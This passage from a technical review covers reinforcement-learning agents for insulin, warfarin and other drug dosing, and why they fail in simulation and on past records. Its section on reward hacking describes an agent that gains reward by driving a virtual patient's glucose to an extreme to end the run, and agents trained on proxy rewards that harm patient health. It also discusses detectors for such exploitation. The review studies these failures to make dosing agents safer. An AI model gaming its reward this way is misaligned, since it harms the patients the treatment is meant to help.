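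Lv and colleagues used meta-learning to train an insulin agent that adapted to each virtual adult with about six days of data, but it caused severely low blood glucose after large unannounced meals. Fox and colleagues transferred a trained agent without meta-learning and saw new failures while it adapted. One reason Kwon and colleagues give for adapting the forecasts instead of the policy is that a policy may break its safety limits while it learns on the patient.

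Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the danger by restricting the agent's actions. Their actor-critic agent could only multiply the three terms of a standard bolus calculator (for the meal, the current glucose and the insulin still active) by factors between 0.2 and 2. It first learned on an average virtual patient and then on each individual for 180 simulated days. During the individual training, the factors could not go below 1 when glucose was high or above 1 when it was low.

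The researchers then tested the agent for 90 days on ten virtual adults and ten adolescents. In adults, time in range was 80.9% with the agent and 74.1% with the calculator. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the agent and 5.5% with the calculator. In adolescents, the agent raised time in range from 54.9% to 61.6%.

Zhu and colleagues did not report how the shared policy performed before the personal training, so the benefit of personalising it is unknown. The calculator also kept the same settings throughout. The personal training takes six months, which is a long wait, because there are only three or four meals a day to learn from. They suggest a larger learning rate or an earlier stop, though the resulting policy would be less than optimal.

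### How much insulin needs change

A policy that fits a patient today may not fit next year. Automated insulin systems are good for measuring this change because they record how much insulin a person received under continuous adjustment. Royston, Ware and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, followed 48 children and adolescents using a model predictive controller for up to four years after diagnosis with type 1 diabetes.

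| Measure | First 3 months | Months 42–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Total insulin per day | 27.2 units | 65.7 units |
| Basal insulin per day | 11.8 units | 40.9 units |
| Bolus insulin per day | 15.4 units | 24.7 units |
| Glucose in range | 82.2% | 65.3% |

The total doubled in the first year, probably because the participants were losing their last insulin-producing cells. Growth and puberty may also have contributed, but the study had incomplete data on weight and none on puberty.

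Insulin needs also varied from day to day. The coefficient of variation was 22% to 24% for whole days and 44% to 52% for nights, compared with about 19% for whole days in young people of similar age with established diabetes. According to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, adults with type 2 diabetes vary the most, although many still produce some insulin. *Coming of age*, a review of automated insulin delivery, lists shifts in insulin sensitivity around menstruation among the possible causes of changing insulin needs.

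This daily variation makes slow drift hard to detect. A dose that doubles in a year rises by about 6% a month. If single days vary by 22%, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of almost 6%, even if the days are independent. An agent that compares this month with last month can therefore barely distinguish drift from chance. With two-month averages, the rise is 12% and the standard error is 4%, so drift is much easier to detect, but the agent needs four months of data.

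### Why old data misleads both approaches

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL for 90 days, and then by only 25 mg/dL. Ten days after the change, a patient model that weights all days equally estimates the effect at 47.5 mg/dL. If glucose is 100 mg/dL above target, an agent relying on that estimate gives 2.1 units when the person needs 4.

The usual remedy is to give old data less weight. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day after it, the estimate falls to about 34 in the same ten days, and the dose rises to 3 units. But the estimate is also noisier, because it now uses the equivalent of 19 days of data instead of 100. With daily variation of 22%, its standard error is 5% instead of 2.2%. No single weighting is best for everyone, because old data should lose weight faster for a patient who is changing than for a stable one.

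Outdated data is more dangerous when a patient's insulin needs fall, because the agent gives too much. Many patients' needs fall soon after diagnosis, when their remaining insulin-producing cells partly recover.

When a patient changes, old data makes a model-free agent's value function inaccurate. Basic Q-learning gradually overwrites old estimates, but only for the states and doses that the patient experiences again. A deep agent that reuses stored experience replaces them more slowly. With a store as large as the one Fox and colleagues used, a month of new five-minute readings would make up less than 1% of each training batch if the agent sampled the store evenly. Slow updating did no harm in their simulator, where the patients never changed.

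Zhu and colleagues' agent instead replays surprising experiences more often. This should help it adjust after a change, because new results differ from its old estimates. Once it has adjusted, however, the old experiences become the surprising ones, and replaying them moves its estimates back towards their old values unless it discards those experiences.

A patient model has an advantage because one revised estimate changes every future dose. This helps only if the model includes the parameter that changed. If a person's own insulin production stops and the model represents only insulin sensitivity, the sensitivity estimate will fall to account for the higher insulin needs, and predictions after meals may be poor.

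Hidden-parameter models don't automatically solve the problem either. Killian and colleagues assume that each patient's hidden parameters stay constant during treatment and that the agent receives a signal when a new patient begins, but there is no such signal when a patient drifts. Kwon and colleagues' model could follow a changing patient by refitting its weights to recent data, but their seven-day tests were too short to show slow drift.

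A fixed policy can adjust to some changes in a patient without further learning. If its inputs include several hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, it can give more insulin when the drug's effect weakens. A clinician can also update a setting that scales the policy's output, such as the basal rate in Fox and colleagues' agent.

The controller studied by Royston and colleagues is the best evidence that a model-based system can track changes in a person over time. It continually adapts to the person's total daily dose, daily pattern and needs around meals. The basal insulin it controlled rose about 3.5-fold, while the boluses, which users gave themselves, rose 1.6-fold. Even so, time in range fell by 17 percentage points. The researchers suggest that users may have missed boluses or kept outdated carbohydrate settings, and the controller could not fully make up for either.

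### Simulations with changing patients

Several model-free insulin agents have coped with variation within a virtual patient. Zhu and colleagues obtained their results with insulin sensitivity varying by 30% within the day. Daskalaki and colleagues' daily agent also coped well with changing sensitivity. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* reports that its offline agent's benefits held up when patients varied.

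Regular variation is much easier to handle than drift. Zhu and colleagues varied insulin sensitivity in a smooth wave and gave their agent the time of each meal, so it could learn a fixed rule, such as giving more insulin at breakfast. The changes in Daskalaki and colleagues' simulation also followed a schedule, and each run lasted only two weeks. Neither simulation included a patient whose insulin needs double within a year, as they did in the newly diagnosed children.

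## When do these agents behave unpredictably?

An agent can fail even on a patient who exactly matches its training data and never changes. Averages tend to hide such failures, since a policy can keep glucose in range for months and then cause one episode of fatal hypoglycaemia. Model-free and model-based agents fail in different ways, some of which are much easier to detect before treatment than others.

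### Same method, different agent

Training depends on chance. A number called the random seed fixes the network's starting weights and exploratory doses, and the simulator's meals and sensor errors. Changing only the seed can produce a very different policy, as it did for the memoryless chemotherapy agent of Kiram and colleagues. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm called RCPO, helped by a forecast-based safety check, kept glucose in range 84% of the time in virtual patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump, but with a spread of about 10 percentage points between seeds.

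The insulin agents of Fox and colleagues also changed from one training round to the next. Their glucose control would suddenly collapse and then recover, so the choice of which version to keep mattered a great deal. The researchers compared three ways of choosing and counted the ten-day tests in which a virtual patient's glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

| Version kept | Tests ending in catastrophic failure |
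|---|---|
| The last one trained | Almost half |
| The one with the lowest average risk in a ten-day check | Nearly a fifth |
| The one with the lowest risk among those that never went below 30 mg/dL in the check | 0.07% |

The training was the same in all three rows, so the low failure rate depends heavily on the filter. Nobody could use this filter on a real patient, because it rejects a dangerous version only after that version has controlled the patient's insulin for up to ten days.

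Fox and colleagues trained three agents per patient from different random seeds. When they kept only the best of the three, the failure rate fell from 0.07% to zero, while time in range barely changed (72.7% to 73.0%). The drop in failures could be due to chance. The original rate amounts to about six failures in 9,000 tests, and keeping one agent in three leaves 3,000 tests. Even if the selection made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no failures in those.

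More varied training reduced failures more clearly. In seven difficult virtual patients, 2.05% of tests failed when every training run repeated the same random meals and sensor errors, compared with 0.15% when these changed from run to run. One virtual adult accounted for most of the failures.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

The agents that Fox and colleagues transferred from one virtual patient to another failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day tests, or 0.22%. None of these failures occurred in the 450 tests from the first five test seeds, which cover more than 12 years of treatment. If the true failure rate is 0.22%, there would be no failures in 450 tests about 37% of the time.

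A tester would need about 1,350 tests, or 37 years of simulated treatment, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the agents with a failure rate of 0.07%, a tester would need about 117 years of simulated treatment.

If the risk is the same in every ten-day period, a failure rate of 0.07% adds up to about 2.5% per person per year. The risk for real patients would probably be lower, because the virtual patients never eat to correct low blood glucose. Conventional methods also failed in the same simulator, the PID controller in 0.12% of tests and the standard basal-bolus formula in 0.26%.

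Fox and colleagues found only five failures when they shortened the tests to three days, and concluded that longer tests have a higher failure rate. But the rate per day was similar, at 1.9 failures per 10,000 days in the short tests and 2.2 in the long ones. So the total number of days tested seems to matter more than the length of each test.

### Values that run too high

Q-learning can make an agent overestimate the value of its doses. Each update uses the highest value estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

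If six doses all have a true value of −5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about −3.7. The agent uses that estimate to update the value of the previous state, which then becomes too high as well. If this happened at every step, the errors would accumulate to about 11 points with a discount factor of 0.9, and to about 125 with a factor of 0.99.

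Repeated experience normally shrinks these errors, but it shrinks them least for doses the agent rarely gives, so those doses are the most likely to seem better than they are. The warfarin agent that raised one virtual patient's INR to 29 had this problem because it had hardly any experience of high INRs.

*Double Q-learning*, which Alizade and Hajipour used for chemotherapy, reduces the bias by keeping two sets of value estimates. One set is used to select the dose and the other to value it, so a dose overestimated in one set does not automatically receive an inflated value.

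Estimates can also grow without limit. Imagine a very simple value function that multiplies the amount of active insulin by a single weight, $w$. A virtual patient's active insulin rises from 1 unit to 2, and the reward is zero. The estimate is $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, so the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma\, 2w - w)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every repetition multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After 50 repetitions, $w$ is more than 100 times as large, even though the reward was always zero. Learning from what happens after the 2-unit state would reduce $w$ again, but an agent that learns from stored experience may replay one step far more often than the next.

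Deep networks have many more weights but can enter the same loop, because changing one estimate also changes the estimates used to correct it. To counter this, Fox and colleagues computed the targets with a slowly changing copy of the value network and used a loss function that limits the influence of very large errors. Both remedies are common, but their agents still had the collapses described above.

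### Doses that jump

An agent that ranks doses with a value function can behave unpredictably when two very different doses have almost the same value. If it estimates −10.0 for no insulin and −10.1 for 5 units, a small change in the glucose reading can reverse the order and make the agent jump from no insulin to 5 units. Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues' quarterly insulin agent made a similar jump when a patient's body mass index crossed 25.

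When a drug acts slowly, abrupt changes in dose can lead to large swings in glucose. Insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working, according to Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. An agent that doses every five minutes makes 18 decisions in that time. If it ignores the insulin already given, it may repeat the same correction until glucose drops much too far.

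Safety rules can also cause glucose swings, as the fixed-rule layer did in the safe reinforcement learning study. Even without those rules, virtual patients with type 1 diabetes had very unstable glucose under PCPO, a badly trained policy. Their glucose had a coefficient of variation of about 50%, compared with 28% to 37% under the other seven algorithms.

### Every experiment is a dose

An agent that explores on a patient gives some doses that it does not estimate to be best. Suppose it chooses every five minutes from the six doses that Basu and colleagues used, 0 to 5 units of insulin, and picks at random 5% of the time. It would then give about 14 random doses a day, averaging 2.5 units each, or about 36 units in total. Eight of the ten virtual children in Fox and colleagues' study need less insulin than that a day.

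The errors do not cancel out, because an agent cannot give a negative dose. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes that this kind of exploration could not be justified outside a formal trial.

Too little exploration is also risky, because it leaves gaps in what the agent has learned. Patient models have the same problem, since they cannot separate the effects of insulin and food if the two always occur together. A designer can keep the experiments small, as Daskalaki and colleagues did by reducing the noise when glucose was in range, but smaller experiments provide less information.

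### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in its reward instead of doing the intended task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a daily practical problem.

Fox and colleagues' all-negative reward had a loophole, because extreme glucose ended the run and stopped the losses. Suppose the agent loses 20 points per step when it controls glucose poorly. With their discount factor of 0.99, continuing indefinitely gives a total discounted reward of −20/(1 − 0.99) = −2,000. Driving the patient's glucose to an extreme, which loses 100 points per step for ten steps and then ends the run, gives about −960, so the agent scores higher by doing that. If the agent could control glucose well enough to lose only 5 points per step, continuing would give −500 and would be the better choice.

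The incentive to use this loophole is therefore strongest early in training, when control is poor. Consistent with this, Fox and colleagues found that a penalty for ending a run this way cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% in six virtual patients for agents trained from scratch. Agents transferred from another patient could already control glucose and did not need the penalty. For them, Fox and colleagues added 100 points to every reward, so that continuing was nearly always worth more than stopping.

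A reward can also leave out something that matters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in the same glucose simulator to minimise health risk, but judged them by the cost to a patient with little money, counting \$1,350 for each emergency visit caused by low glucose and \$0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks achieved lower health risk than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall.

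Many doctors would call that a success. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,200 units of insulin, over two months' supply for most of the virtual adults. Whether the agent misbehaved depends on whose goal we judge it by. Still, the result shows that a more capable agent can move further from a goal that its reward leaves out.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) judged agents by the virtual patient's health but trained them with a reward that favoured saving money on insulin. The training reward looked reasonable because it was correlated with the health score in ordinary treatment. The table gives the median health score over five seeds, in thousands, where higher is better.

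| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the money-saving reward | −599.0 |
| Same reward, with doses kept close to the reference policy's | −73.4 to −74.8 |
| Same reward, with glucose and doses together kept close to the reference policy's | −47.6 to −48.9 |
| Trained on the health score itself | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues show that an agent can choose doses only slightly smaller than the reference policy's and still leave glucose far outside the healthy range. If a person needs 1 unit of insulin an hour and receives 0.9, the shortfall adds up to 2.4 units after a day. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that shortfall would leave glucose 120 mg/dL higher. This helps explain the middle rows of the table, where restricting the doses only prevented the disaster, while also restricting the glucose levels produced an agent much better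 than the reference policy.

A designer can also try to repair the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from a similar money-saving reward and learned a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{original}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The method repeatedly compared runs by the current agent with runs by a reference policy, and adjusted $g$ to lower the reward for behaviour that lost the comparison. An agent trained on the repaired reward was better for the virtual patient's health than the reference policy, and the repair needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a computer made the comparisons using the true health score, so the study does not show how well the method would work with doctors' judgements.

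When the researchers kept training on the repaired glucose reward for longer than they had while fixing it, the patient's health eventually got worse again. This did not happen in their traffic and pandemic simulations. A reward can therefore be adequate for a moderately trained agent but fail for one that trains longer.

### Patient models with the wrong insulin effect

Ordinary accuracy tests barely measure how well a patient model predicts the effect of a different dose. Because people often take insulin at meals, when glucose rises, a network can forecast glucose well and still have learned that insulin raises it, especially if the meal records are missing or unreliable. Kushner and colleagues warn that a controller using such a network might treat low glucose with more insulin, which could be fatal. They trained several networks on data from the at-home phase of a clinical trial. With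 standard training, the networks predicted glucose accurately but got the effect of insulin wrong.

Automated insulin systems create the same problem, because they give more insulin when glucose is already rising. *PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) tested six models on the records of 25 people who used such systems. At moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, it added a 2-unit correction dose to each model's input and checked whether the forecast fell or at least did not rise.

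| Model | Median error 30 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | Forecasts that did not rise with extra insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent network (GRU) | 15.8 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.2 | 71% |
| Convolutional network guided by physiological equations | 16.2 | 85% |
| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | 17.5 | 1% |
| Physiological equations alone | 18.9 | 100% |

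The table's errors are for periods with basal insulin records, and its percentages are medians over all periods and forecast lengths. The most accurate model usually predicted that extra insulin would raise glucose, while the least accurate always predicted that it would lower glucose, because its equation allows no other result. Choosing a model by forecast error alone would therefore select one that is dangerous for planning doses.

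A model that correctly predicts that insulin lowers glucose can still lead a planner to choose too high a dose if it underestimates the effect. In the guided network, a 2-unit correction lowered the one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. If that response stayed proportional, a planner would need about 26 units, roughly half a day's insulin for an adult, to lower the forecast by 50 mg/dL. A planner that looked further ahead might choose less, since insulin works for much longer than an hour. Zhang, Que and Wang designed the network to give warnings, not to choose doses.

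They also checked how reliably the equations alone could be fitted to each person by refitting them to 100 random selections of that person's days. The estimates of usual glucose, and of how fast glucose returns to it, were stable in everyone. The estimated strength of insulin, which a dose calculation depends on most, was among the least certain. It varied by half its average value or more in 28% of the fits with basal records.

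*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) also warns that digital twins, which are models meant to imitate one person, may treat correlations in the data as causes if they are not constrained.

### Planners that find the mistakes

A planner tends to pick doses whose forecasts are too optimistic because of the same selection effect that inflates Q-values. A more thorough search makes this tendency worse.

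Suppose many plans are equally good, and the forecast for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. The plan with the best forecast will look about 25 mg/dL better than it is if there are six plans, 50 mg/dL better if there are 100, and 77 mg/dL better if there are 10,000. The effect is smaller in practice because similar plans usually share some of their errors, but a faster computer would not fix it.

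The worst errors tend to occur on inputs outside the training data. Kushner and colleagues describe a network's *domain of validity*, roughly the region spanned by its training examples. Checking each input separately can fail to detect a combination that falls outside this region. For example, a person's records may include 10-unit boluses and readings taken without food, but never both together, because large boluses were given only with large meals. Limits on each input would allow this combination, and the planner might consider it whenever glucose is high between meals.

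A model can make wrong forecasts even inside the region, as the networks that learned the wrong insulin effect did. An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad plan if the harm comes after the forecast ends, as it did in the simulation with a four-hour horizon. Wrong equations, such as the proportional ones for tacrolimus, cause more systematic errors than a poorly trained network.

Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, account for some of the error with quantile regression. This method estimates limits that future glucose should stay above or below in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. A planner can then reject a dose if the lower limit is dangerous, even when the central forecast looks safe. However, the limits are only as reliable as the data, and may be too narrow for a dose the person has never taken.

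### What shows up before treatment

Software can compare a patient model's forecasts with later readings and stop relying on the model when the differences grow. A glucose forecast of 140 mg/dL followed by a reading of 60 is an obvious warning.

Smaller errors take longer to find. The guided network's median error was about 25 mg/dL when forecasting one hour ahead. If it also underestimated the effect of a correction dose by 30 mg/dL, a designer could not detect this from a single reading, but probably could from the average over a dozen corrections. The designer can find the problem before anyone is treated by changing the dose in the model's input and checking how the forecast changes.

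A model-free policy makes no forecast to compare with the patient's reading. If glucose is high an hour after a dose, the policy may be bad, or the patient may have eaten. The designer has to check which dose the policy gives in each state, which becomes less practical as the number of inputs grows. The propofol policy of Padmanabhan and colleagues is based on a table of 400 values, which a person can read in full. The warfarin agent used only age, genes and the latest INR, so a plot of dose against INR would have shown where its dose went up instead of down. Fox and colleagues' policy takes 96 numbers, and testing just a high and a low value of each would require about $10^{29}$ combinations.

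Mathematical checks can cover whole ranges of inputs at once. Kushner and colleagues calculated bounds on how a network's forecast can respond across a range of inputs, such as all insulin doses between two limits. These bounds can establish that more insulin never raises the forecast within that range. They also trained networks that passed this test with little loss of accuracy. Others have developed similar methods for networks that control a physical process, which could in principle check a dosing policy. Such a check can establish, for example, that the dose never falls as glucose rises, but not that the dose is the right size.

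Automatic alarms are less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a trusted one to flag policies that had begun to exploit their reward. In traffic and pandemic simulations, each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Such an alarm might also miss the money-saving insulin agent, since its doses can look almost normal.

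Monitoring the patient's condition would work better there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording real measures of success separately from the reward. Checking time in range would quickly reveal an agent that saves money by leaving glucose high. It would not reveal rare failures, because a policy can have an excellent average and still cause a fatal glucose low once in several decades of simulated treatment.

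Hard limits, such as a maximum dose or a rule to withhold warfarin at a high INR, block single extreme actions, but they have to suit the patient. When Fox and colleagues gave everyone the same dose range instead of scaling it to each patient's basal insulin rate, the median risk score in four difficult virtual patients rose by 13%.

Limiting the size of each dose does not prevent repeated small errors. The agent can still give too little insulin, and ten permitted doses in a row can add up to an overdose. Limiting the total insulin active in the body helps prevent such an overdose, provided the software correctly estimates how quickly insulin wears off.

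A rule that stops the pump at low glucose often acts too late. Kushner and colleagues report that insulin can remain in the body for more than seven hours, and commercial pumps deliver no drug that raises glucose. If 3 units are still active and each lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, stopping the pump at 80 mg/dL leaves enough insulin to lower it by another 150 mg/dL. Only food or emergency treatment can then prevent a severe low.

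## Can past treatment records replace trial and error?

An agent that learns from past records gives no experimental doses, so training it puts no patient at risk. Records are also plentiful, because intensive care staff measure and treat patients around the clock and warfarin clinics log every INR and dose. Most intensive-care agents, and the largest warfarin study, therefore use this approach, called offline learning. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, reviews 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested an agent prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 evaluated agents only on past records.

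A record shows what happened after the dose a patient received, but not what another dose would have done. If a patient's glucose fell from 220 to 160 mg/dL on 2 units of insulin an hour, an agent has to estimate the effect of 4 units an hour from other patients who received that dose. The estimate will be poor if nobody in a similar state received it, or if those who did differed in some way that affected the outcome.

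### Staying close to recorded doses

Q-learning tends to overvalue doses it has little experience of, and an offline agent can't correct this by trying them. Model-free offline methods therefore favour doses that doctors, or an earlier controller, actually gave. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* compares three of them:

- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a second network to generate doses like those in the records, and chooses only among doses close to these.
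- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates of unrecorded doses and raises those of recorded ones.
- TD3-BC, an actor-critic method, penalises the policy for moving away from the recorded dose.

For each recorded state $s$ and dose $a$, TD3-BC looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high value of

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the value estimate counts. Suppose the recorded dose is 2 units and $\lambda$ is 1. The agent estimates a value of −10 for 2 units, −8 for 3 units and −2 for 6 units, but it has no data on 6 units. Without the penalty it would give 6. With the penalty, the three doses score −10, −9 and −18, so it gives 3.

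The same penalty would discourage the agent from choosing 6 units even if that really were the best dose. It can also favour a dose that nobody gave. If half the doctors gave 2 units in a certain state and the other half gave 6, the average penalty is smallest at 4.

### Distrusting uncertain predictions

A model-based agent can learn a patient model from the records and then try out doses on the model. To stop it from exploiting the model's mistakes, designers can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

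$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \kappa\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty, for example as the disagreement between several networks, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the records contain many 3-unit doses but no 8-unit doses. The networks' glucose forecasts differ by 4 mg/dL for 3 units and by 40 mg/dL for 8 units. If the predicted rewards are −2 for 3 units and −1 for 8 units, and $\kappa$ is 0.05, the adjusted rewards are −2.2 and −3. The agent therefore gives 3 units, although 8 units had the higher predicted reward.

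This approach allows a dose that is not in the records if the networks predict similar effects for it. This makes it more flexible than staying close to recorded doses, but the networks may all make the same error.

Even an inaccurate patient model may be more useful than records alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* describes an earlier experiment by Fox on one virtual adult. The offline agents learned competent policies but did worse than an agent trained in an imperfect simulator.

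### Offline insulin agents

In the same 2022 paper, Emerson, Guy and McConville tested offline learning on the 30 virtual patients of the UVA/Padova simulator. Their simulated treatment records came from a PID controller tuned to each patient, with random variation added to its doses. Each agent learned from 208 days of one patient's data and then controlled that patient's basal insulin for ten days at a time.

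| Method | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 | Tests ending in extreme glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent soft actor-critic, trial and error | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC did better than the controller whose data it had learned from. Part of its advantage may come from an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed, which the controller did not receive. The agent trained by trial and error looks especially bad because Emerson and colleagues tested the last version trained. The same choice had made almost half of Fox and colleagues' tests fail.

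The quality of the records mattered a great deal. When trained on data from a worse-tuned controller, TD3-BC still outperformed that controller, with 3.9 percentage points more time in range and 4.7 points less time below 70 mg/dL. But its time in range was 13.2 points lower than when it was trained on data from the best controller. TD3-BC needed about 100 days of data to outperform the controller, and did poorly with three weeks of data.

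Sensor failures of up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day, also cut time in range by 7.3 percentage points. The software filled each gap in the data with the target glucose value, so the agent could not distinguish a missing reading from perfect control.

In the follow-up, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, the patient draws a line under their past glucose chart to show how closely the treatment matched their goals. A program learns a reward from these drawings and adjusts the policy, while a penalty keeps its doses near those of a policy trained for safety. The patient can change $\lambda$, which controls the strength of their preferences, with a slider. The method lowered a glucose risk score by 15% compared with a PID controller across common goals, but only in three virtual patients and with computer-generated drawings.

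Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, used the records of 12,209 real intensive care patients who received insulin infusions, with 376,310 decisions to keep, change or stop the infusion. They trained agents with CQL and another model-free offline method. They estimated that both would do better than the recorded treatment, but no patient received the agents' doses.

### A warfarin agent trained on clinical trials

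In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues used data from four trials that had compared warfarin with newer blood thinners in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They developed their agent on data from 22,502 people in three of the trials and tested it on data from 5,730 people in the fourth. The trials had assigned people to warfarin at random, but doctors chose the doses.

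The agent uses BCQ to choose among seven changes to the weekly dose, from a cut of more than 20% to a rise of more than 20%, based on current and earlier INRs and doses. It receives one point for each day the INR is between 2 and 3. The researchers assumed the INR moved in a straight line between tests. For example, if it rose from 1.8 to 2.3 over ten days, it would enter the range on day 4, and the agent would receive about six points before discounting.

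Nobody had followed the agent's advice, so the researchers compared the 903 clinics in the fourth trial by how closely their doses matched what the agent recommended. They did the same for a simple published rule, which leaves the dose alone when the INR is in range and otherwise changes it by 10% or 15%, also pausing treatment when the INR is very high.

| For each 10% increase in a clinic's agreement | Agent | Simple rule |
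|---|---|---|
| Change in time in range (points) | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| Change in rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeds | −11% | −10% |

Despite its huge dataset, the agent did only about as well by this measure as a very simple rule. Adding age, weight, other medicines and similar patient information did not improve it. The researchers suspect that the version with this information learned coincidental patterns that did not hold in the fourth trial.

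Agreement could also result from good control rather than cause it. When a patient's INR is in range, most clinics and the agent would leave the dose unchanged, so a clinic with easily controlled patients would show both high agreement and good control.

Petch and colleagues tested whether the clinics that agreed with the agent simply gave better care. If so, their patients on dabigatran, one of the newer drugs, should also have had fewer strokes and bleeds. These events fell by only 4% for each 10% increase in agreement, and the fall was not statistically significant. However, the difference between this and the 11% fall could be due to chance, so better general care may explain part of the result.

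The agent also learned to copy doctors' decisions when the reasons for them were missing from its inputs. It sometimes recommended a dose change that made no sense given the INR. The researchers traced these recommendations to cases where doctors had paused warfarin, for example for emergency surgery, and then resumed it.

### When the dose depends on the patient

*Confounding* occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. In intensive care, the sickest patients often receive the most vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and they are also the most likely to die. An agent without a good measure of how ill patients were could learn that the drug causes death.

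Confounding can also hide a drug's effect, because doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response (*titration*). Patients who are sensitive to warfarin and those who are resistant end up with similar INRs on very different doses, so the dose can seem to make no difference.

Patient models have this problem too. Maurel and colleagues trained neural networks on virtual patients who had each received either 400 or 800 mg and given six blood samples. In one version, they assigned the doses at random. In the other, people who eliminated the drug quickly were more likely to receive 800 mg, so the two groups had similar exposure. Because of this, a network from earlier research learned only about half of the true dose effect.

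Maurel and colleagues then had each network predict the same patient's exposure at 350 and at 850 mg. They divided the predicted effect of the dose by the true effect, so a correct prediction scores 1. After training on titrated doses, the earlier network scored 0.46 and their own network scored 0.81.

For patients who had received 800 mg, the earlier network overestimated exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88%, and the newer one by 8%. A planner relying on the earlier network would therefore raise and lower doses by too much. The network still fitted the doses in its training data almost as well as before.

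The newer network resists confounding because each dose adds to the amount of drug in the body but cannot alter the part of the network that represents the patient. When the researchers let the network use the dose to infer what the patient was like, it lost its dose response, as the earlier network had. Bayesian estimation had the lowest error, at 2.6% for both random and titrated doses. It used the simulator's own equations, which already specify how exposure depends on the dose.

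Confounding can also enter through the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied the records of 44,894 people with strokes in South Korea. The agent chose between six drug combinations, not doses, and its reward depended mainly on disability three months later. The agent appeared to do better than doctors by 0.0101, a tiny but statistically significant advantage ($p = 0.0002$) on a scale where one step of a seven-level disability score is worth about 0.17.

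A person's later disability depends largely on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded the agent only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.291$). The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect of treatment, but Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27%, too little to explain the fall.

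### A timing flaw in sepsis agents

Agents for sepsis usually choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Hospital staff do not follow that schedule, so researchers divide each patient's stay into four-hour windows and average the measurements in each.

Shengpu Tang of Emory University and other researchers have identified a flaw in this procedure. The average can include measurements taken after the dose. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 mmHg at 8 a.m., a doctor immediately starts a vasopressor, and the next three hourly readings are 70. The average for the window is 65, so in the training data the doctor appears to have given the drug at a pressure of 65, and the emergency is hidden. The agent also learns from readings that would not yet be available when it had to choose a dose.

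The recommended fix is to pair each dose with measurements from the previous window, but Frost, Vaidya and Harris found that this can reverse cause and effect. If the pressure was 75 between 4 and 8 a.m., the data now show a vasopressor given at 75 and the pressure then falling to 65, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure.

One study examined the records of intensive care patients on insulin. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same time window, processing the data reversed their order more than 70% of the time.

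To measure how much harm this does, they trained three kinds of offline agent on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes, with irregular times between decisions. With four-hour windows, every agent did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. These figures cover all the effects of using windows, including the way averaging hides dangerous highs and lows, and may not apply to sepsis.

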